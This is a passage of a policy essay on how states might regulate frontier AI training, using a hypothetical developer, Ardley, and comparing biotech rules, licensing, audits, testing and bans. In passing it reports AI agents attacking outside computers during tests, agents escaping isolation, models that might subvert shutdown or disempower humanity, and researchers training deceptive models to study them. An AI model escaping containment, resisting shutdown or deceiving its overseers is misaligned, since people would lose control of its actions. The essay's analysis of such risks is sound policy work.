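The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Following them was a condition of NIH grants, so a company that paid for its own research could ignore them. Over the next two years, Congress considered several bills to cover private laboratories but passed none.

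Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines legally binding on all its laboratories, which Congress had not done nationally. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for recombinant DNA work, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It referred the question to a board of residents who were not experts in the field, including a nun who worked as a nurse. After months of testimony from scientists on both sides, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council adopted an ordinance that applied the guidelines, with additions, to both publicly and privately funded research in the city.

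The biotechnology industry grew in Cambridge despite the ordinance. Biogen, one of the earliest companies in the field, set up there in the early 1980s, and the city now has one of the world's largest clusters of biotechnology firms. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are probably the main reason, though a company may also prefer a settled rule to a dispute with its neighbours.

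Nobody is known to have suffered the harm that the scientists of 1974 feared, and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Critics of regulation can say the danger was imaginary. The scientists could answer that they did not know this in 1974, and that most of the work stopped for only seven months. The pause was easier than one would be in AI today, because it affected a small field that depended mainly on public grants and had hardly any products to sell.

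### Rules for making pathogens more dangerous

A later dispute is about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The experiments that worry people most make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term entered public debate in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects that changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such research helps scientists prepare vaccines for mutations that may arise naturally. Opponents say it has not led to vaccines or treatments, that scientists might learn as much from computer models, and that one laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

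In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service, the pause affected 18 projects and contracts, 7 of which later received exemptions. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing projects before funding them, which no other agency did. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime.

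The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, and reviving an extinct one. An independent board must review research that might produce such an outcome, and should normally finish within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

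The U.S. policy on dangerous gain-of-function research prohibits only federal funding for it, although the director of NIH announced the policy in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first "explicit prohibition" on such research. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute. A privately funded scientist's obligations therefore depend on where she works and on the pathogen.

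- At an institution that receives federal money for life sciences, she may do the research, but the institution must report it to its main funding agency every year.
- At a laboratory without federal money, the policy only encourages equivalent precautions and warns that a laboratory without them may find it harder to get federal funds later.
- If she works with a pathogen on the government's list of "select agents", such as the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, she needs official permission to possess it and prior approval for certain experiments, whoever pays.

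The select agent rules carry legal penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) calls them a partial exception in the United States, which has no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The rules apply only to listed agents, so they may not cover a dangerous new virus.

Governments like funding conditions because they need little legal justification. As the Office of Technology Assessment explained in 1981, the state has no constitutional duty to pay for research, so it may attach many kinds of conditions to its money, as long as it does not discriminate without a compelling reason. These conditions are of little use against frontier developers, which get their money from investors and customers. To bind Ardley, the state would have to pass a law and defend it against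 claims that it violates Ardley's rights.

### Five objections to forbidding science

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope argued against bans on kinds of research in *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009). They accepted that the law already restricts how scientists work. But they objected that the law is too imprecise for a changing science, that a country cannot enforce a ban abroad, that nobody can predict what a ban will prevent, and that legislatures are slow to correct mistakes and swayed by improper influences. The gain-of-function rules are a good test of these objections because officials wrote the latest version 17 years after the article.

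The complaint about imprecision is well founded. The 2026 policy covers any pathogen, whereas earlier rules concentrated on particular ones, and it depends on phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the wording will cause confusion. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. But a precise list would miss anything its drafters had not thought of. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praises the policy for leaving borderline cases to individual review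 for this reason.

There is less evidence on enforcement abroad. After the 2014 pause, the Congressional Research Service said that the pause might push research to countries with fewer restrictions, delay it, or lead scientists to leave the field, but it did not find that any of this had happened. The 2026 policy is meant to reduce the problem by denying funding to research in countries the government distrusts or in places with inadequate oversight, but it cannot stop a foreign laboratory that funds its own work. Ardley could make a similar point about rivals overseas, but it is not entitled to be careless because companies elsewhere are.

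Nobody yet knows whether the policy will save lives or lead to more deaths. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The effects of allowing the research are uncertain too, so the uncertainty is a reason to make bans narrow and temporary rather than to rule them out.

Delay has been a problem. President Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than 14 months. The order also called for a strategy on privately funded research, and any necessary legislative proposal, within 180 days. In November 2026, Jones Day (2026), a law firm, still described further action on private research as something for a working group to explore. The executive branch was this slow when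 acting on the president's instructions, so a divided legislature might take even longer.

Politics influenced the rules too. The order accuses the previous administration of recklessness and refers to COVID-19, whose origin is still in dispute. This gives scientists a reason to doubt that officials weighed the evidence calmly, though the order's concern about laboratory accidents may still be justified.

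Marchant and Pope preferred codes of conduct, voluntary standards and restrictions on publication. The 1974 pause shows that voluntary restraint can work in a small profession, but competing companies have more to lose by stopping. The Cambridge council thought it needed a law even for laboratories run by respected universities.

Most of the five objections are much weaker against a rule about containment. An official who requires Ardley to protect its weights from theft does not have to define a branch of science or guess what the company will discover. If the rule is too strict, Ardley will have spent too much on security, but the research will still exist.

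### Is a training run an experiment?

A training run is like an experiment because nobody can be sure of the outcome. It is also like manufacturing, because it produces a working product. The argument that it is speech is weak, because the company has not published anything.

The safety of an activity depends more on what it leaves behind than on what people call it. An astronomer who observes a star produces only measurements, while a virologist who modifies a virus also produces a virus that could infect someone if it got out. Ardley's run would leave weights that a thief could copy. Its agents could also do damage before the run ended, since agents have already attacked outside computers during internal tests.

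In other industries, products usually take a long time to get from the laboratory to the public. A chemist who discovers a drug needs a factory before many people can take it, so regulators have time to step in. A developer that has trained a model can run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough computers. This weakens the usual reason for regulating leniently until a product is ready for sale.

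The gain-of-function policy treats computation as harmless until it leads to laboratory work. It does not prohibit software that designs new pathogens unless a foreign person or institution of concern is involved, though it calls for a group of officials to monitor the field. This approach may be sensible for a program that only predicts how a protein folds, but it would be a poor rule for an AI agent, which can break into a computer without any laboratory work.

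Most AI research is nothing like Ardley's run, and a safety requirement can leave it alone. Suppose that a licence covers only training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's SB 1047, and that a university group has 100 advanced chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁶, so to reach the threshold the group would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁶) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 79 years.

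Ardley would need about 24,000 such chips to do the same work in four months. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, but it would exempt nearly all academic research from the licence.

Some safety research needs more careful treatment. To learn how deception develops, researchers sometimes train a model to deceive. Virologists defend gain-of-function work by arguing similarly that people must create a danger on a small scale to prepare for it. The argument is stronger for AI as long as the model is too weak to do harm and stays in a sealed computer system. It weakens as the model becomes more capable, and a researcher who wants to train a deceptive frontier model should expect to meet the same conditions as Ardley.

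Private research that consists of ideas, analysis and small experiments deserves more protection than a product. A frontier training run deserves some of that protection too, so the state should need a better reason to forbid the run than to keep a finished product off the market. But the state may require precautions against theft and escape during this stage, because a model could be stolen or escape before it is released.

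### Where to attach a licence

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. The state could require a licence for any of them. In Smith's example, Microsoft, which supplied computing to OpenAI, would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, one licence could cover the whole process, or the state could require a licence only for deployment but make the company show at that point that it had trained the model safely.

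| Licence attaches to | What an inspector can examine | What it may miss | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Physical and computer security | Dangers that depend on the particular model | Light for most users, though costs may rise |
| Training run | The developer's plan, containment and partly trained versions | Dangers that appear only in the finished model | Heaviest, because research stops until the office agrees |
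| Deployment | The finished model and its safeguards | Theft, escape and accidents before release | Light during training, with a risk of refusal at the end |

A data centre licence interferes least with research, because the inspector does not need to know what the customer is studying. It would address much of the question about theft and put part of the duty on the building's owner, which in Ardley's case is another company. But a secure building is not enough if an Ardley employee can copy the weights from home.

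Officials have the best evidence when they license deployment, because they can examine an existing model. Smith objects that a rival country could steal the model from an insecure data centre before anyone applied to release it. Requiring developers to prove afterwards that they had trained the model safely would give them a motive to take care, but refusing a licence would not recover stolen weights. Ardley might also prefer to hear about a problem before a four-month training run. And if the law defined deployment as offering a model to customers, a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without a licence.

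A training licence comes early enough to prevent all of this, but officials would have to decide when they had the least evidence. They would also be ruling on research itself, so they might be tempted to judge whether it was worth doing. The law could allow them to consider only Ardley's precautions, not the subject of the research or the opinions a model might express. The select agent rules are a partial precedent for requiring approval of a private experiment, though the officials who apply them know which pathogen is involved.

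Prior review can also work without formal approval. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plan to the FDA, and it may start after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. Under a similar rule, Ardley would submit its security plan and could begin its run if the office had not objected by the deadline. A slow or understaffed office could no longer stop research by failing to act, but it might let a dangerous run go ahead because nobody had read the plan.

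The EU's AI Act does not regulate most research, but it already requires some disclosure at this stage. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training. Officials then know which training runs to watch, and the company can keep working.

### Publishing a dangerous idea

Ardley's researchers may also want to publish what they learn. American courts protect publication better than experiments, but in *United States v. Progressive* (1979) a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article because he thought it was dangerous. The article, by the journalist Howard Morland, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had put the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made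 such information secret no matter who discovered it.

Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb in a garage, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He recognized that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but he feared that wrongly ruling for it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The office applies the same precautionary reasoning to Ardley, and the judge found it strong enough to justify a prior restraint.

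The injunction lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found a government report with similar details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it rests on one judge's decision and is weak precedent for another.

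Officials had a similar problem with the bird flu studies. In early 2012 they called the virologist Michael Imperiale to a meeting in Maryland to read two unpublished papers. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that a foreign government considered one of them too dangerous to post or email. An advisory board had first recommended leaving out important details, but it supported publication after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. In both countries, officials considered secrecy after the researchers had already made the virus.

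These cases are a reason to doubt Marchant and Pope's preference for limiting publication over limiting research. A limit on publication is harder to defend in US courts than a limit on experiments, and it fails once someone else finds or leaks the same facts. A containment rule at least reduces the danger from the virus or the model itself.

It makes sense to treat AI papers differently from model weights, because a reader who learns Ardley's training method from a paper still needs thousands of chips and a skilled team to use it, while someone who downloads the weights has the model itself. The office could therefore stop Ardley from publishing a dangerous model's weights on much weaker grounds than it would need to stop a paper. To block the paper, it would have to show that particular passages would help someone cause a disaster soon, and that the information was not already public.

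## Choosing the least restrictive requirement that works

Even if Ardley accepts that the state may regulate its training run, it can object that the office has asked for too much. Under the proportionality test, a restriction fails if a less intrusive measure would have served the aim about as well. A legislator can check this by starting with the lightest requirement, asking what danger it would leave in place, and moving up only if that danger justifies the extra burden. Governments have passed or proposed laws at nearly every level of strictness, so legislators can compare real texts.

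### Liability and insurance

The least restrictive approach is to let Ardley train its model and make the company pay for any harm. Ardley needs no permission and can choose whichever precautions work best for the money. Legal economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when this is enough. Liability works well if companies understand their risks better than officials do, and if lawsuits cost less than running a regulator. It works badly if a company cannot pay for the harm it causes or can expect to escape a lawsuit.

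AI developers do know more than officials about their own models, but they may be unable to pay. Suppose Ardley has $2 billion in assets and its training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is

$100 billion × 1/1,000 = $100 million.

Ardley cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. Suppose better security would cost $20 million and halve the risk. It would reduce the expected damage by $50 million but save Ardley just $1 million, so a company that thought only about money would not buy it.

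Compulsory insurance narrows this gap, because an insurer can charge more for poor security. But in this example, Ardley's insurance and assets would have to cover $40 billion before the savings matched the cost of the security. That is more than twice the amount the American nuclear industry can raise, which is about $16 billion. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, that money comes from private insurance that reactor owners buy and from contributions they must make to a common fund after a serious accident. Insurers are also nervous about AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large ones had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

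In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes extending liability to near misses. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. The company would then pay while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The method also fails if a company's first accident is the catastrophe itself.

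Liability is better suited to the harm that AI agents have already done. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Nozick's argument about compensation implies that liability may be enough for damage of this kind. The state needs something stronger to prevent accidents that Ardley could never pay for.

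### Disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

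Disclosure places little burden on large developers, since the leading companies already publish safety frameworks. Requiring it makes it harder for them to abandon a promise quietly, and officials learn from incident reports about accidents that customers never notice. California also protects employees who report dangers, which matters because they may be the first to know that a company has broken its own rules.

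The main weakness is that the company writes its own commitments. A company that commits to a precise security standard risks a penalty if it falls short, so its lawyers may prefer vague wording. Ardley could publish a framework with weak security and fully comply with it. If its revenue is below $500 million, it would not need to publish a framework at all, however dangerous its planned model. Disclosure is enough when other people can act on what they learn, but the public cannot improve the security of Ardley's servers.

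### Audits

An audit checks whether a company does what it says. Illinois adopted SB 315 in 2026, which adds independent audits to duties much like California's and New York's. It covers the same large developers, and penalties for repeat violations can again reach $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Illinois does not license the auditors.

A federal bill would license some of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft law in June 2026 and introduced its safety provisions in July as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill uses two size thresholds, both measured over three years:

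- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows it.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a federally licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

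The bill would let the licensed organisation see unredacted records at any time, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

An audit can expose a bad safety system without stopping a good one. An auditor who had examined how OpenAI isolated its agents might have found the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. Audits also have unusually broad support. In Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representative Sam Liccardo lists disclosure and outside audits among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates accept.

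An auditor paid by its client has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. The *FRONTIER Act* tries to prevent such leniency by barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. A licensed organisation could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The June draft was weaker in one respect, because it would have made these organisations immune from lawsuits over models they had audited.

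The standard they would apply is a more serious problem. The *FRONTIER Act* treats precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year and cause 8,200 expected deaths. It would meet the standard even if inexpensive security could prevent half the deaths. Under HSE's rule, companies must make risks as low as reasonably practicable, so the developer would have to add the security. The bill would also have a private organisation weigh cures against epidemics, although that choice belongs to the public and its representatives.

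The size thresholds leave gaps too. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A company like that could spend more than $1 billion on AI and avoid an audit because it had no revenue. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if cheaper training let smaller companies build dangerous models.

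For Ardley, the main limit of an audit is its timing. The first audit would be due within 90 days of the company passing the size threshold, so it might come most of the way through a four-month training run. An audit is enough unless thieves could copy a dangerous model before it takes place, in which case the state needs to impose a security duty that applies earlier.

### Duties to reduce the risk

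The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks posed by their most capable models as well as describe those risks. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

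This kind of duty fixes the main weakness of California's law, because a company cannot comply by promising little. It still lets the company start work without permission and choose how to protect its model. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply.

The objection is that nobody can be sure in advance what "adequate" means. An ambitious official could keep asking for more, and a cautious company might delay a useful product. Thierer told a House committee that over-regulation had "decimated" Europe's digital technology sector. Europe's technology companies do trail America's, but they did long before the AI Act, which also binds American companies that sell models in Europe. Legal uncertainty can still hurt users. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though its main concern seems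 to have been data protection law.

A specific security duty may be the least restrictive rule that works against theft. The state could tell Ardley which kinds of attack its servers must withstand, let it begin the run, and send inspectors to check. This would burden Ardley less than waiting for approval, but the inspection would have to come before the weights were worth stealing. Ardley could reasonably ask why the office did not try this first, and the office would have to answer that an inspector might find the weakness too late, or that a fine would not persuade the company to fix it in time.

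### Mandatory government testing

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed that the government run its own tests. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a seven-year programme at the Department of Energy and require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model, including an open-source one, without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

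The bill sets no pass mark, so a company could still release a model that did badly, as long as the company had taken part in the programme and supplied what the department requested. The results would go into yearly recommendations to Congress, which could then decide whether to require licences. This is less restrictive than requiring approval before release, and it sensibly has Congress gather evidence before deciding what to prohibit.

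Government testers can also run some tests that private auditors cannot. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so its staff can tell whether a model's answer would help someone build one. A company cannot run that test properly, because the facts it would need are classified.

Critics doubt that the programme would remain limited to gathering evidence. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow, and notes that the bill provides no new money. An underfunded department could test slowly and delay releases, even if models did not have to pass. The bill also defines loss of control to include any behaviour contrary to a model's instructions, which could cover an ordinary software fault. If officials collected the weights of every frontier model, they would create a very attractive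 target for foreign spies.

A less restrictive option already exists. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share some models with the government before release. If every frontier developer takes part and gives the testers what they need, making the scheme mandatory would add little. The case for a mandate depends on whether some companies would refuse to take part, or would stop cooperating when they expect a bad result.

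### A charter to operate

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would go much further. No company could operate as an AI company without a public charter, renewed every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on charters for smaller ones. High-risk models would have to pass safety tests in government facilities before release. Executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and companies that abused their market power could be ordered to break up.

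Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the charter plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators also have to meet public terms before they do business. A charter lets the state examine the whole organisation, and managers would probably fear losing it more than a fine. Requiring approval before release could also stop a dangerous model from being released, whereas an audit would only report the danger.

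Many of the conditions have little to do with catastrophic accidents. Companies would have to recognise unions and give them a board seat, and they could not own both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them. A company that had proved its models safe could still lose its charter because of how its board was structured. Some voters may want these rules for other reasons, but a legislator should justify each one by its own purpose.

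Letting Congress decide is also risky. American states once created companies by passing a special law for each, which encouraged applicants to buy favours from politicians. Partly to end this, New York passed a law in 1838 that let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank. Having Congress vote separately on each large AI company would bring back the older system, with its opportunities for corruption and for punishing political enemies.

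Jayapal has not turned the framework into a bill, and the framework does not yet define "AI company". A broad definition could include a three-person firm that sells a translation app. The proposal to test high-risk models before release would be easier to defend without the rest of the framework.

### A halt

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most restrictive option here. It defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems, and it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and MeriTalk's *Sen.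 Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that a court could force a company to dissolve.

Supporters of a halt argue that every milder requirement depends on somebody knowing how to make the technology safe. If nobody does, they say, audits and tests can show a disaster approaching but can't prevent it. Some people who build AI accept this argument. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. The engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

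The technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This is a strong objection to a long halt, though its weight depends on how likely a disaster is.

The bill's definition is weaker. Current models already match people at many cognitive tasks, and the summary does not define "a broad range." MeriTalk's description also includes dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Someone facing 20 years in prison is entitled to know whether the definition covers a planned model.

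The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government acted. Officials finished their policy on gain-of-function research more than ten months late, and setting up an agency would be a bigger task. Ardley might have excellent security and still be unable to train. A narrower bill could pause only runs with a specific dangerous feature, set an end date and require Congress to vote again. Before choosing an indefinite pause, the state would need strong evidence that the narrower bill would leave a grave danger in place.

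### Which of these are law

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main threshold | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations; over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same | Same, with faster reporting | $3 million for repeat violations |
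| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Same | Same, plus independent audits | $3 million for repeat violations |
| *FRONTIER Act* | House bill, under revision | 10²⁶ operations; two size tiers | Framework and audits; licensed assessors for the largest | $1 million per violation per day for these duties |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk | Test models and reduce risks | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
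| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Senate bill | 10²⁶ operations | Take part in government tests | No maximum; at least $1 million per day |
| National AI Charter | Framework only | Any AI company | Obtain a charter; pass tests before release | Perjury charges; break-up orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both houses | Capability | Stop | 20 years in prison; dissolution |

The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their supporters would then have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Those majorities make safety legislation more likely to reach a vote, but they fall short of the two-thirds each chamber needs to override a presidential veto.

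### What a fine means to different companies

A penalty can make a mild duty harsh for one company and almost meaningless for another. Another *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers the June draft, which applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that broke one rule for a whole year could owe

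$1 million × 365 = $365 million.

That is 73% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, but only about 0.5% for one with revenue of $70 billion. The larger company takes in about $192 million a day, so it might rationally pay the fine if complying would delay an important product, while the smaller company might not survive the fine.

A company that just met the lower threshold in the *FRONTIER Act* might have averaged less than $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending. A full year's fine would exceed the two combined. A court would not have to impose the maximum, but a small company might settle a doubtful case because it could not risk losing.

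The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. At 3%, a company with revenue of $70 billion could be fined up to $2.1 billion, nearly six times the American maximum for violating one rule for a year. A legislature could also rely on court orders to comply, which bind companies regardless of their wealth. The June draft allowed federal and state attorneys general to seek such orders.

### Do safety requirements entrench the largest companies?

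The computer scientist Jeremy Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power. He compared general-purpose models to computers and pens, which nobody can design to work only for good purposes. A government that insists on safe models therefore ends up restricting who may have them, he argued. A few companies and officials would keep the full versions and use that advantage to gain still more power, while everyone else would get limited products. He preferred to keep models open and regulate how people use them.

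No American legislature has since required frontier developers to hold a licence, so nobody has tested his prediction directly. But much of what he feared happened without licensing. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Few companies can afford that. Companies also began to restrict access themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws.

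The evidence about fixed compliance costs is better. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines websites after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the short run, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Small suppliers lost business because websites preferred companies whose compliance they trusted.

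That law applied to companies of all sizes, whereas the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois put their main duties on the largest developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) says the $500 million threshold in the June draft would cover companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A start-up below the threshold might gain a small advantage over them.

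The objection is stronger for companies just above a threshold. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 0.007% from one that earns $70 billion. The objection is stronger still for more restrictive requirements. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no minimum revenue, and it also covers anyone who substantially modifies a large model. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that established developers may cope with federal testing and licensing while start-ups suffer most. A legislature can reduce the problem by paying for the tests and letting small companies share approved security services, but it should not exempt a dangerous model from all safeguards because its owner is small.

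Differences between state laws add to the cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, thinks inconsistent rules are particularly hard on smaller businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The extra cost is probably modest for the frontier laws, since a company that reports an incident within 72 hours in New York can send the same report to California.

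### Why OpenAI and Anthropic support rules

Leading developers ask for safety requirements, which may seem suspicious if the requirements are a burden. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California passed it, and OpenAI now wants every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate. A company might do this to burden its rivals, to avoid 50 different state laws or to win customers' trust. It might also believe the danger is real but fear losing business if it takes precautions alone.

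Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, but the companies' choices suggest that self-interest influences which rules they support. Anthropic had already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little change from it and obliged less careful companies to catch up. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required more of developers, and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead of the states. A requirement can still protect the public when it also suits a large company.

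A legislator should therefore ignore the endorsement and ask, much as the Supreme Court did in *Dent* and *Smith v. Texas*, whether a competent newcomer could qualify. A standard that Ardley could meet is fair even if OpenAI can meet it more easily.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Another objection is that strict rules are useless if people can get a similar model from a foreign company or download its weights. Liccardo says competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. The strength of this objection depends partly on how far the alternatives lag behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months. Both estimates rely on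 test scores, which may overstate the ability of a model trained to do well on popular tests.

A three-week delay to improve Ardley's security would use up about a tenth of a seven-month lead. If foreign companies kept the same pace, a 14-month pause in the United States alone would use up all of it and leave American developers seven months behind. So competition from abroad is a weak reason to reject a short security check and a much stronger reason to reject a long national halt. Sanders answers that the United States and China should negotiate limits on the most dangerous AI, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did for nuclear weapons. An agreement would remove much of the objection, but only if each side could check that the other was complying.

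Better security would also slow foreign competitors. A rival that steals Ardley's weights catches up at once, without paying for the training run. Even without stealing weights, a rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had done this with millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts. Requiring developers to protect weights and detect such accounts would help preserve the lead that opponents of regulation want to keep.

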